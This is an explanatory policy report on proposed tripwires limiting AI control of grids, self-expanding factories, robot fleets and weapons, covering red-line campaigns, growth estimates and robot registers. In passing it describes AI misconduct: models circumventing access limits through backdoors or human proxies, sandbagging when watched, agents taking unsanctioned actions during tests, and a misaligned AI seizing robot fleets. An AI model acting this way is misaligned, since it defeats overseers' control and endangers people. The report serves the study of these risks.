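# Proposed tripwires on AI control of physical infrastructure and weapons

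## What a tripwire on physical power is

A tripwire on physical power is a measurable limit on how much of the physical world AI systems may control. People agree on the limit ahead of any danger, and they also agree on what they will do if AI systems reach it. Physical power here means control over things that make, move, supply or destroy: factories, robots, power grids, water works, weapons. Researchers, campaigners and some governments have proposed limits on all of these, but most of the proposals are red lines, which prohibit a use, behaviour or capability outright. A red line becomes a tripwire only when somebody fills in the parts that a bare prohibition leaves blank. A complete tripwire has five:

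- The quantity: something that a person can count or measure, such as the share of a region's generating capacity that AI systems can switch without asking anyone.
- The threshold: the value of that quantity at which people have agreed to act.
- The observer: whoever takes the measurement, with enough access to take it properly.
- The response: what has to happen after a crossing, and who has to do it.
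- The time allowed: how long they have.

Nobody can choose the last of these freely. The lead time is the time between the crossing and the point after which the response would no longer work, and noticing the crossing and responding to it must together take no longer than that. If the observer reports once a year and the response takes another year, the tripwire is useless against a change that takes eighteen months, even if the threshold is well chosen.

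The red line "AI must not control the grid" is vague because "control" could cover software that forecasts demand, software that recommends switching actions to an engineer, or software that opens the breakers itself. The threshold appears to be zero, which read literally would put every grid in breach on the first day, since grids have relied on automatic protection for decades. The red line also omits who checks for a breach, what the response is, and how long it may take. A more complete version would let AI systems hold execution authority, meaning the ability to carry out a physical action without a person approving it first, over at most 5 percent of a region's generating capacity. The energy regulator would check the operators' control logs every quarter, and if the share went above 5 percent, the operators would have thirty days to return the excess to control-room staff. The numbers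 are only illustrative, and 5 percent may be a poor threshold, but people can debate it and check whether an operator has exceeded it.

Advocates of red lines know about this problem. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by a group that includes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, says a red line should be clear and measurable, obviously unacceptable to cross, and the same everywhere. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests marking one boundary where the conduct is definitely acceptable and another where it definitely is not, then narrowing the grey area between them case by case. On the power grid, an AI system that forecasts demand is definitely acceptable, and one that can black out a region with nobody able to refuse is not. A system whose recommended actions are approved by an engineer at a rate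 of four hundred an hour is somewhere in between. A tripwire would need a rule for that case, and the natural one is that human approval counts only when the person has the time and information to say no.

### From what a model can do to what it controls

The idea entered AI policy through model testing. Holden Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, built on what he calls if-then commitments. A company or government promises to have risk mitigations Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay deployment or development if necessary. Capability X is the tripwire. By December 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this type, and sixteen companies had announced plans for something similar.

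Karnofsky gave five criteria for choosing a tripwire. A plausible threat model has to connect the capability to harm. The mitigations have to be difficult, because nobody needs to make elaborate promises in advance about an easy fix. The potential damage has to be very large even after society has had a chance to adapt. He looked for a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. The capability has to be described concretely enough to guide a test, and it has to be one that might emerge relatively soon.

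This produced six candidates. Two concern chemical and biological weapons (advising a nonexpert, and strengthening a state's programme), two concern cyber operations, one concerns cheap and effective mass persuasion, and one concerns the automation of AI research. Karnofsky paired his candidates with what he called limit evals, the hardest tests anyone could in principle run. In one example, the model guides an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as producing a weapon of mass destruction. A model that passes might still lack the dangerous ability in the real world, but there would be no practical way left to show that, so people should act on the strong possibility that the model has the ability.

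That gives a quantity, a threshold and the outline of a response. Karnofsky deliberately left enforcement, transparency and accountability to others, and much of the observer's work is in those areas. He also pictured AI as a remote worker that could converse, write code, make plans and use the internet but couldn't do jobs requiring physical presence. This was a sensible way to keep the list short in 2024, but it means that none of the six tracks how much machinery an AI system runs.

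The machinery an AI model controls can matter independently of the model's ability. For example, a middling model might steer two hundred thousand warehouse vehicles through one update server, while a far more capable model proves theorems on an isolated computer. The theorem-prover would rank as the greater worry on any capability test. But a fault, a theft or a bad instruction in the warehouse model reaches all the vehicles at once because they share a control channel, whereas in the theorem-prover it affects only what appears on a screen. A modest model that controls many machines may therefore matter more than a brilliant one that controls none, though brilliant models rarely stay on isolated computers.

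Capabilities and physical control also have to be observed differently. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that training establishes a model's capabilities and every system built on the model inherits them. The developer can therefore test for them in one place. Physical control builds up later across thousands of owners, none of whom sees the total.

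### The case for measuring physical control, and the objection to it

The argument for physical tripwires starts from the present situation, in which people can correct or remove an AI system that misbehaves. They can do this partly because they have superior force: they can enter the building, cut the power, and overcome any machine that gets in the way. They can also live without the system, since essentials such as running water remain available after they switch it off.

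Both conditions are matters of degree, and ordinary decisions can weaken them. A grid operator might lay off its night shift because software does the job better, and some years later nobody on the staff has ever restarted a substation by hand. An army might buy drones that need one supervisor for every ten, then one for every hundred. Each decision can be reasonable for the people who make it, and none looks like a loss of control, so there is no natural moment to object. People therefore have to measure how far the conditions have weakened and agree beforehand on the level at which they will stop, while stopping is still easy.

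It helps to track dependence and force separately, because either can become a problem without the other. A country with no armed robots could still depend too heavily on the AI system running its water supply to switch it off. The measure for dependence is manual fallback, the tested ability of people to run a system after they have removed AI control. Force calls for something closer to a count of machines, with extra weight for large numbers on one control channel.

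Two steps in this argument are open to doubt. First, it assumes that the erosion is gradual. If a manufacturer could give a model authority over machines already in the field with one software update, a threshold on fleet growth would give little warning. A threshold on what the update server can reach would do better. Second, it is unclear whose power this is. AI-run machines belong to companies and states, and as long as the owners can override them, it seems fair to count the machines as the owners' strength. The argument needs cases in which the owners formally have an override but can't use it, because the staff are gone or the losses from a shutdown would be too great. This is a reason to measure execution authority and fallback, and to give legal ownership little weight.

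The main objection is that a highly capable system might win without holding visible physical power. It could break into machines it was not given access to, or persuade or pay people to act on its behalf. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, experts who met in London in December 2025 raised a similar worry, that a capable model denied access to infrastructure or money might find a backdoor or talk a human proxy into getting them. There is some evidence that a system's formal permissions are a poor guide to what it can reach. Schwab and colleagues cite accounts from July 2026 of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests, including nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs at the UK AI Security Institute.

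The reply is that physical tripwires address only one route to a loss of control, the slow accumulation of machines and dependence, and that other safeguards have to address the rest. That seems right, but it means that a low reading on a physical tripwire gives no reassurance about a system that can achieve its goals by hacking or persuasion. Such a tripwire is useful for mediocre systems that are in use everywhere and would pass capability tests. It also helps with sandbagging, another of the London experts' worries, in which a model behaves differently when it detects that people are watching. A model cannot change the number of forklifts in a warehouse as easily as it can underperform on a test of its own abilities.

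### Who has proposed what

The most prominent demand for international limits is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched the campaign at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* counted more than 200 signatories at the launch, including ten Nobel laureates and senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but said it would be hard to turn the words into action. The organisers now list more than 300 prominent figures and over 90 organisations. They urge governments to agree on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026.

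The campaign gives examples of red lines but endorses none, leaving the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Some examples concern physical power directly, such as bans on giving AI systems nuclear launch authority and on lethal weapons without meaningful human control. Infrastructure appears only as a target, in an example about releasing cyber agents that could disrupt it. The organisers want any future treaty to contain a list of prohibitions, auditable verification and an independent body to oversee it. In the terms used here, that would supply an observer, but not the quantities, the thresholds or the time allowed.

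The London meeting went into more detail. It was a closed session of the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law, held on 4 December 2025, and it brought together 76 experts from 16 countries, including people from the OECD, UNESCO, national AI safety institutes and frontier AI companies. In facilitated groups they named risks that they thought nobody should ever permit, then discussed whether anyone could define, measure and enforce a red line against each. Seven domains emerged:

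1. large-scale manipulation, psychological exploitation and children's safety
2. loss of control
3. chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
4. offensive cyber capabilities
5. autonomous control of critical infrastructure
6. lethal autonomous weapons and military escalation
7. human rights and justice

Under the proposed tripwires, AI could recommend actions on infrastructure but never execute them without human intervention. A person would also have to confirm any lethal engagement involving weapons.

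The Future Society presents the red lines as ideas that gathered notable support, without full consensus. The session ran under the Chatham House rule, so outsiders cannot tell whether a given idea had the backing of a safety institute, a company or two academics. The Future Society also helped to organise the session, analysed the transcripts and co-runs the campaign that the session was meant to advance. The document is best read as a good list of what informed people worry about. Many participants thought that red lines risk becoming purely symbolic without technical verification. The nearest thing to a tripwire in the document is perhaps a proposal for automatic restrictions once AI capabilities pass certain milestones, but the thresholds are "yet to be defined".

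The Global Call's organisers report that the same six domains came up independently at every one of their workshops, the London session included. The six are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. Set against the London list, manipulation and children's safety have become two items, and infrastructure and human rights have dropped out. Limits on AI weapons can therefore claim a place in whatever convergence exists, while limits on AI control of power and water cannot yet. (The convergence itself is softer than it sounds, since the same campaign convened the workshops.)

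National law does little to fill the gap. Schwab and colleagues mapped rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, counting the European Union as one and leaving out the United States and China. Only 22 percent of the provisions they found were in binding law. Prohibitions covered uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities, so enforcement tends to come after harm has occurred. Almost every body that evaluates AI could observe but lacked the power to respond to what it found. These rules were also not written with grids or robots in mind.

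### Where the end-2026 goal stands

The headline demand of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026. Further down, the call describes a more modest result for the same date, either a UN General Assembly resolution that welcomes red lines and invites negotiations or a joint ministerial statement that launches negotiations on a binding treaty. As of early December 2026, governments do not appear to have delivered the agreement or the more modest result.

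Governments have come closer to a tripwire than a sceptic might have guessed in 2025. On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. According to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), they also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. Such a body would have most of the parts of a tripwire, but its thresholds would concern capabilities rather than physical power, and convening states is a weak response. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign.

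France then formed its own coalition. On 9 November, six countries and ten AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, accepting that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks alone (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing, but that the signatories set no shared risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. CeSIA, which co-manages the Global Call, said the declaration is weak.

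Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the United States and China, the two countries whose agreement would matter most, as moving apart. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he urged the Security Council to work towards common baselines for frontier AI and common methods to verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). These requests came about five weeks before the campaign's deadline, so governments will very likely miss its main goal. The G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December is the last event this year on the London experts' list of opportunities. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham,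 has said that he wants to broker a global AI agreement during the United Kingdom's G20 presidency, which follows the summit.

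## Limits on factories that run and expand without people

Neither the London experts' list nor the Global Call's list includes factories. The case for limiting them comes from separate work on economic growth. A company today can build a second factory, but it can't produce the workers to staff it, so the size of the workforce limits physical production. If AI-controlled machines could do every job involved in making more machines, their output could be used to expand production further, and growth would compound. Whoever controlled those factories, whether a company, a state or the AI systems themselves, could gain physical power very quickly.

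### Machines that make the machines

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar set out the argument in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The process starts with AI directing human workers. Each worker might wear a camera and a microphone, so that an AI system can watch the work and give advice on the spot. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this stage could raise physical output about tenfold. Roughly a factor of two would come from bringing ordinary workers up to the level of the best, three from running every firm as well as the top firms, and two from office workers moving into manual jobs. After that, people reach the limits of how efficiently a human can work. Demand for more labour then pays for robots that take over one task after another, until the machines can make more machines without help. (A third stage,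 in which microscopic machines do the building, is too remote for anyone to write a limit for.)

Davidson and Hadshar expect a whole network of factories to replicate, with each one making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. They think individual robots probably won't be able to copy themselves. A humanoid robot contains 20 to 40 reducers, the gear units that let a small motor lift a heavy limb, according to Denain and Rivière (2026) in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI. If a robot plant has no staff but buys its reducers from a plant full of machinists, the network can't expand faster than the machinists can work. An inspector who visits only the robot plant could easily conclude, wrongly, that the network can expand without people.

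The model in *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) has separate terms for the robots built by human-organised industry and those added by a robot-operated network. The second term rises with the number of robots already at work. Only this term can produce runaway growth, so a limit aimed at that growth has to distinguish between the two sources of robots.

### How fast the stock could double

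The usual measure of speed is the robot doubling time, which is how long the world's stock of robots and other automated machinery takes to double. Forethought estimates it in two ways, both assuming today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI to control the machines.

The first way is to ask how long industry takes to produce its own weight in equipment. If a factory worth $1 billion turns out $1 billion of new plant a year, the stock can double in a year. If it turns out half a billion, doubling takes two years. US manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, and 5.4 / 2.6 is about 2.1 years. (The note prints billions, which must be a slip, since manufacturing is about a tenth of an economy worth more than $25 trillion. The ratio is the same either way.)

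Some corrections lengthen this doubling time. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and the calculation leaves out the cost of labour, which is very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital. But an unstaffed factory can run day and night, which Davidson and Hadshar think outweighs the labour cost. Very capable AI managers might also cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Davidson and Hadshar estimate a doubling time of a year or less.

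The second way is to ask how soon a humanoid robot would pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock would work three times the hours, and if it also worked as well as the best people, it would do twice as much per hour. Its work would then be worth $240,000 a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar calculation and adds that outside investment could make the number of robots grow faster than their own earnings would allow.

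Five months is too short, because today's price includes only a thin slice of the cost of the factory. Suppose that the maker spreads that cost over ten years. If the stock is to double every T years, each generation of robots has to pay for new factories within T years, so the factory part of the price goes up by a factor of 10/T. In thousands of dollars, a robot breaks even when

240 × T = 100 × [(1 − s) + s × 10/T]

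where s is the share of today's price that pays for the factory. Forethought gives the multiplier but no value for s. If s is a fifth, T comes to about 13 months; if it is a half, 19 months; and if the factory accounts for the whole price, two years. That fits Forethought's corrected range of one to two years, which also allows for the extra expense of building in a hurry. Taking out the human engineers and managers whose pay is in the current price might halve it again, to about a year or less.

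Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on this second method, and they call the whole piece a rough research note. They are also not entirely consistent. The main text gives initial doubling times "on the order of a year", while the appendix ends with "a few years". By their count, the most recent actual doubling took six years. They expect growth to speed up as experience makes robots cheaper, with the growth rate doubling after one to five doublings of the stock. If it took three doublings, and the first three lasted a year each, the next three would take eighteen months in total.

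Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reached about the same figure from much better data. Binder used US government tables showing what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment each holds to compute the fastest rate at which the economy could expand if it reinvested everything. Each industry had to cover its running inputs, its worn-out equipment and its share of the new plant. A fully automated economy using 2017 American methods would double roughly every year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included. If half the output went to people, doubling would take 20 months. The technical version, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, includes a pessimistic case in which robots and computing are ten times as expensive and the economy still doubles in just over two years.

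These rates apply to an economy that has already shifted to machinery and metals. Starting from today's economy, Binder expects overall production to take several years to double and electricity generation to take about four.

Some economists expect automation to raise output much more slowly. In Jones and Tonetti's model, tasks that still need people are weak links that hold back all the others. They find that output is only 4 percent higher by 2040, and 19 percent higher by 2060, than it would be without the acceleration. (They warn that the paper is very preliminary, and they used ChatGPT to estimate the rate of automation.) Binder answers that people freed from other tasks can move to the remaining ones, so if one task in twenty still needs a person, production could grow twenty-fold before it ran short of workers. That seems right, but it assumes that displaced workers, such as accountants,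 can do whichever tasks are left.

The main question is whether physical work will be automated almost completely, and that can't be settled with growth models. *Part 1* concedes that the standard forecast of slow growth may be correct if it is read as a prediction that full automation won't happen. One reader of *Part 1* argued more narrowly that production of the most advanced computer chips would be very hard to double every year. Binder replied that chips are too small a part of the capital stock to matter much, but admitted that he hadn't looked into it in detail.

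### What to measure

Doubling time is the obvious candidate for a tripwire, and it has the best data. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), the world's stock of industrial robots grew by 9 percent in 2025 to 5 million. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots that year, 354,000 of them in China. The stock has more than doubled in seven years, and at 9 percent a year the next doubling would take about eight. The federation expects 806,000 installations in 2029, far too few to double the stock in a year.

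The answer changes completely with the type of machine. Denain and Rivière estimated yearly production and how fast it has been doubling:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Drones | about 16 million | 33 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 42 months |
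| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 98 months |

A tripwire set at one year for each type of robot would already have gone off twice, once for humanoids that people mostly buy for research and marketing. A tripwire on the total count would mainly track robot vacuum cleaners. Weighting machines by their value or by the work they can do would help, but people would have to agree on the weights. Manufacturers could also game a count by classifying a robot arm as a machine tool, or by building one large machine instead of ten small ones.

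A fast doubling doesn't show that machines are doing the building. Denain and Rivière looked at wartime surges in the production of tanks, aircraft, shells and drones, and concluded that a similar surge in demand could bring arms, drones and wheeled robots to doubling times of 10 to 16 months, assuming ordinary human managers and workers. Doubling time works as a first alarm, but someone then has to find out what caused the growth.

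The share of production steps that need a person is closer to what people worry about. The nearest published statistic is robot density, which the International Federation of Robotics defines as the number of working industrial robots relative to the number of employees. In a June release, the International Federation of Robotics (2026) put it at 1,220 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees in South Korea, 449 in Germany and 166 in China. Robot density is a poor substitute because a plant with a thousand welding robots may also have a thousand workers, and a national average doesn't show how many factories, if any, run without people.

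Companies know which steps need staff, but if a regulator relied on their reports, some would soon add token workers who press a button at each stage and could not sensibly refuse to. Companies could also split manual jobs into many small steps to raise the share of steps done by people. It would be harder to fake a test in which everyone leaves the building and the regulator times how long production continues. The absence of facilities and systems that only a staffed factory needs might also be a sign. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* lists management offices, driver cabs and payroll systems among the things that production without people no longer needs.

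Even an honest count of steps would miss the first stage of the process, because people still carry out every step in a factory where an AI system tells each worker what to do through an earpiece.

The third candidate is the share of a factory's inputs that other automated factories make, which tests whether the network is closing. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* has a simple model of how this would go. An automated sector starts with machinery bought from the ordinary economy and reinvests everything it produces, so its capital K grows at rate g from its own output and also receives outside investment I:

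dK/dt = gK + I

If outside investment I is steady and the sector starts from nothing, the share of new plant that the sector makes for itself after t years is 1 − e^(−gt). With a one-year doubling time, the share reaches half after one year, three quarters after two and seven eighths after three, so it is informative early on. The share doesn't depend on the size of the outside investment, so a small demonstration project would follow the same curve as a national programme. The tripwire would therefore need a minimum size too.

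The data for this measure are bad. Input-output tables record what industries buy from each other but not whether the supplier had any staff, and they take years to compile, so the most recent detailed American set describes 2017. A regulator would instead have to trace purchases firm by firm. An owner who wanted to stay under the threshold could buy through a wholesaler, import the parts, or keep one staffed workshop at the end of an otherwise unstaffed supply chain.

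The last candidate is the authority to order and build new plant, which is execution authority applied to investment. The measure could be the yearly value of factories and heavy machinery that AI systems commission without human approval. It covers AI-directed human labour as well as robots, because it concerns who decides to expand. Companies already have the records, such as spending limits, purchase orders and building permits, though nobody adds them up for this purpose. A company could cheat by splitting a large order into pieces that each fall below the limit, a familiar tactic in corporate fraud. An executive could also approve whatever the software recommends without reading it. A rule would have to add up related orders and disregard such approvals.

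Of the four measures, the last is probably the best tripwire, and doubling time is probably the best general alarm. The share of inputs would be the most informative if someone could collect the data.

### What people have proposed

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, is mainly about attackers hijacking robots. Among several restrictions on robots, it suggests that governments could draw a red line by banning completely autonomous operations that manufacture, assemble and deliver hazardous materials from end to end, if the economic or social benefits can't justify the extreme risks.

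This is an example in a list, not a detailed rule. It does not define hazardous materials, specify how to measure autonomy or set out a response to a breach, and its condition about benefits leaves the outcome to whoever weighs them. Having one employee anywhere in the chain would arguably make the operation legal. Vermeer and colleagues expect even law-abiding companies to find designs that satisfy the wording of a ban but defeat its purpose, and they doubt that inspections could keep up with the number of robots.

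The ban also covers what a factory makes but not how fast the factory multiplies. If regulators read it broadly, it might still slow expansion, because a self-sufficient network would need acids for its chip plants and probably explosives for its mines, and each of those supply chains would have to include at least one person. By Binder's arithmetic, though, a network that needed only a few people could still grow a great deal.

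In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which calls for delaying superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, quotes its proposed limits on robots. Participating countries would restrict AI-enabled industry to special economic zones, monitor the zones as they monitor data centres, and let production of robots and computing hardware grow at most fourfold each year. In 2032 the United States could have at most 80 million robots, and companies would pay around $200,000 for each permit.

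A factor of four each year is a doubling every six months. That is twice as fast as Forethought or Binder expect a fully automated economy to grow at first, and about the current pace for humanoids. Yet a footnote quoted in a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes the limits on AI progress and robot production as "severe", presumably because the AI Futures Project expects unrestricted growth to be faster still. The cap specifies a quantity, a threshold and an observer. The plan also includes a drastic response if the agreement collapses, which is to bomb the robots or have them destroy themselves. The cap is a think tank's proposal, and no government is bound by it.

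The reviewer largely endorses the plan but expects the robot cap to be the hardest part to negotiate. A per-person limit would cut into China's lead over the United States, and the United States would object to a limit based on how many robots each country already has. Governments would also argue over what counts as a robot. The reviewer would leave the cap out of the main agreement and return to it a year or two later, but also worries that 2032 is a bit late to soften a shock to employment.

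Numerical limits more often apply to the training of AI models. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a detailed draft, would limit the computation used in a training run and rely on tracking AI chips to verify compliance. Advanced chips are easier to track than robots because only a few companies can make them.

### What a limit would cost

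If the growth argument is right, a binding limit would be extremely expensive. As a rough guide, at the $200,000 permit price in *Plan A*, permits for 80 million robots would be worth $16 trillion, around half of what the US economy now produces in a year. By Forethought's figures, a robot would still earn back its permit in ten months. In an economy that doubles every year, a one-year delay halves what people have at any later date until growth slows. Some of the loss would be food, housing and medical care for people who lack them. RAND's more conventional simulations for 2025 to 2045 suggest that embracing AI agents could make the economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster a year, which would leave it about twice as large after twenty years. That estimate covers AI agents in general, not factories specifically.

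If Jones and Tonetti are right, on the other hand, a limit on doubling time would almost never constrain factories and would cost little beyond paperwork. This is an advantage of growth thresholds over a ban on unstaffed factories, which would impose costs from the first day whether or not an explosion was coming.

Binder points out that if one American state's regulations keep the robots out, the factories will be built in a neighboring state, and that the same holds between countries. If production doubles every year, a rival with a two-year head start will produce four times as much, including weapons. A government that took this seriously would be reluctant to respond to its own tripwire unless its rivals had the same one.

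Requiring a person to approve each new plant would restrict production much less than capping output. The fastest large factories in China now take six to nine months to build, so a week of review would add 3 or 4 percent to the schedule. If AI and robots cut construction to a few weeks, the same review would be a serious delay, and owners would have a strong reason to let software approve new plants instead.

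## Registering robots and restricting what they can do

A government that wanted to cap the number of robots, as *Plan A* proposes, would first have to define what a robot is and then count them. American legislators have mostly started with humanoid robots, which are easy to picture but hard to define.

### What counts as a robot

In November 2025 Senators Bill Cassidy and Chris Coons introduced the Humanoid ROBOT Act, which would stop federal agencies from buying humanoids made by companies from China and a few other countries. The bill, the US Senate's *ROBOT Act of 2025* (2025), defines a humanoid as a machine that uses AI, can do tasks that people do, understands spoken or written commands, and has either a head, torso, arms and legs or "any configuration that resembles a human silhouette". A machine has to meet all four conditions, so a manufacturer could apparently avoid the ban by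 selling a humanoid that takes commands only from other software.

It is also unclear which robots resemble a human silhouette. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is* (2026), research fellows Emerson Alden and Amelia Michael point to two-armed robots on wheeled bases, sometimes called mermaids, which several companies now sell. A court would have to decide whether a mermaid fits the description, although an attacker could hijack it or steal data from it as easily as from a humanoid. Another bill, the GUARD Act of 2026, would have intelligence agencies assess whether certain robots belong on a federal list of risky communications equipment. It covers robots that walk on two or four limbs, which excludes mermaids and six-legged robots.

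The foundation's alternative, in *The Two Axes of Robot Classification* (2026), is to describe a robot's body and its autonomy separately. A robot that can both move around and handle objects is a mobile manipulator, whether it has legs or wheels. Autonomy has three levels:

- **Non-autonomous:** a person plans every motion, either in advance or by remote control.
- **Low autonomy:** the robot works out its own motions, such as steering around a pallet, but chooses its actions from sequences that people wrote beforehand.
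- **High autonomy:** the robot can take an instruction such as "load the dishwasher" and decide which items to pick up and where to put them.

High autonomy is similar to execution authority but not the same, since a robot could plan its own actions and still wait for a person to approve them.

Alden and Michael's slogan is "Regulate autonomy, not anatomy". This is good advice for a safety rule but awkward for a register, because autonomy is a property of the software. An update could switch a warehouse robot from following fixed routines to planning its own, and an inspector looking at the machine would see no difference. Under the framework, legislators could address this by covering any robot capable of running a high-autonomy system, whatever it currently runs.

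A robot's capability is still hard to judge from its hardware. High-autonomy robots usually carry graphics processors powerful enough to run AI models on board, but the foundation notes that only the control of individual motions needs an onboard computer, and that planning could in theory happen in the cloud. A register based only on onboard chips would therefore miss a cheap robot with a good internet connection. Registering every mobile manipulator above a certain strength, and recording its computing and software separately, would probably work better. This would exclude robot vacuums, but also fixed factory arms, which a limit on industrial expansion would have to count some other way.

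The foundation also excludes drones, self-driving vehicles and anything that propels itself through water from its definition, because it expects governments to regulate them separately. This makes the laws tidier, but one AI system could control machines of all these types, so somebody would have to add the separate registers together.

### What a deployment report would contain

A useful report on deployed robots would have seven entries:

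- **Number:** how many machines are in working use, by model. Sales figures are a poor substitute, because they include machines that owners have scrapped or never switched on.
- **Location:** the county for most machines, and the exact site for those near refineries, ports or power stations.
- **Owner:** the legal owner, and the operator if the owner leases the robot out.
- **Strength and mobility:** how much it can lift, how fast it can go, whether it can climb stairs and whether it can use tools.
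- **Onboard computing:** how large an AI model it could run with no network connection.
- **Update authority:** who can change the software, and whose digital signature the machine accepts.
- **Remote stop:** whether anyone can stop the machine from a distance, who that is, and when they last tested it.

Owners could supply the first four. Many would not know who has update authority, just as few people know who can change the software in their car. The manufacturer does know, and its update server probably already records which machines request new software. A regulator could therefore get most of the information from a fairly small number of manufacturers and fleet operators, then check a sample against what owners have on site.

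A central list of who has a strong robot at home would be sensitive and useful to an attacker. This is the main reason to record ordinary locations only by county. The regulator could also collect only totals and let each manufacturer keep its own serial numbers, though totals are easier to falsify.

### Why one large fleet matters more than the total

Two countries could each have 1,000,000 capable robots. In one, 100 operators might each run 10,000 robots through separate systems. In the other, 600,000 robots might get their software from one update server, while 40 operators each run 10,000 of the rest.

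Now suppose that attackers have a 5 percent chance each year of taking over any given channel, and that the channels fail independently.

| | 100 equal operators | One dominant server |
|---|---|---|
| Robots on the largest channel | 10,000 | 600,000 |
| Average number hijacked in a year | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Chance of losing at least 600,000 in a year | effectively zero | 5 percent |

The average loss is also the same, so neither a total nor an expected loss would reveal the difference. With equal operators, attackers would typically take over about five fleets a year, probably at different times, and the police and the other 95 operators could deal with each one. With the dominant server, most years would be better, but about once in twenty years attackers would take over more than half the country's robots at once. If the main worry is an irrecoverable loss of control, the number to watch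 is the size of the largest shared control channel.

Concentration has advantages. A large company can afford better security, and if its server had only a 1 percent chance of being compromised each year, the average loss would drop from 50,000 robots to 26,000. It can also repair a flaw in 600,000 machines overnight, while some of the 100 small operators would take months. A single stop command would also reach all 600,000, unless the attackers had disabled it. A government that cared only about ordinary crime might reasonably prefer the dominant server.

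The weakest part of the example is its assumption that the operators are independent. A hundred operators might buy from the same manufacturer, use the same AI model or rely on the same free software. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, report that most users of ROS, a widely used open software system for robots, admit to investing too little in cybersecurity. They also recall that unknown actors tried to plant a backdoor in XZ Utils, a tool distributed with the Linux operating system. If all 100 operators installed a component with a backdoor like that, the largest channel would have 1,000,000 robots on it. A regulator would have to trace control from the operator to the manufacturer and then to whoever supplies the model and the shared software.

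A tripwire on this measure could limit any single channel to 100,000 strong mobile robots, a figure used here only as an illustration. An operator that exceeded the limit would have ninety days to divide its fleet into groups that accept different signatures and receive updates on different days. Dividing 600,000 robots into ten equal groups would reduce the largest channel to 60,000. An operator could cheat by creating ten subsidiaries on paper and keeping all ten signing keys in the same office, so an inspector would have to ask which people and computers can issue an update.

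### RAND's proposed restrictions

Vermeer and colleagues at RAND worry about the same event, in which an attacker or a misaligned AI system takes over a large number of robots before people can regain control. They are most concerned about robots that combine high mobility, dexterous manipulation and enough onboard computing to run artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. A mobile robot can get to a target, a dexterous one can handle doors, tools and explosives, and one with its own computing could presumably keep operating after someone cut its network connection.

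In one hypothetical attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, robots and drones carry explosives to hundreds of oil and gas tanks, while driverless vehicles block the highways and driverless locomotives block the railway. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports handle a third of the country's container shipping. Repairs might be slow if robots had taken over the work and few trained people were left, which is also a problem for manual fallback.

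Under RAND's three-layer framework, manufacturers should first design robots to be safe and then meet security standards against tampering and hacking. The third layer is law, which would include liability, mandatory standards and a few outright bans. Vermeer and colleagues offer their more specific suggestions as examples and say that putting them into practice would take careful thought. Several of these suggestions would directly affect shared control channels.

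One proposal is to allow software updates only when a robot is at rest and plugged into an authorised charging station. This would prevent an update from going wrong in the middle of a task and make it harder to hijack a robot over the air. It would protect less against a compromised update server, because the charging stations would presumably get their software from that server. A robot that charges every night would receive the malicious update within a day. If somebody is watching the first robots to update, though, they would have up to a day to notice the problem before it spread to the rest, rather than a few minutes.

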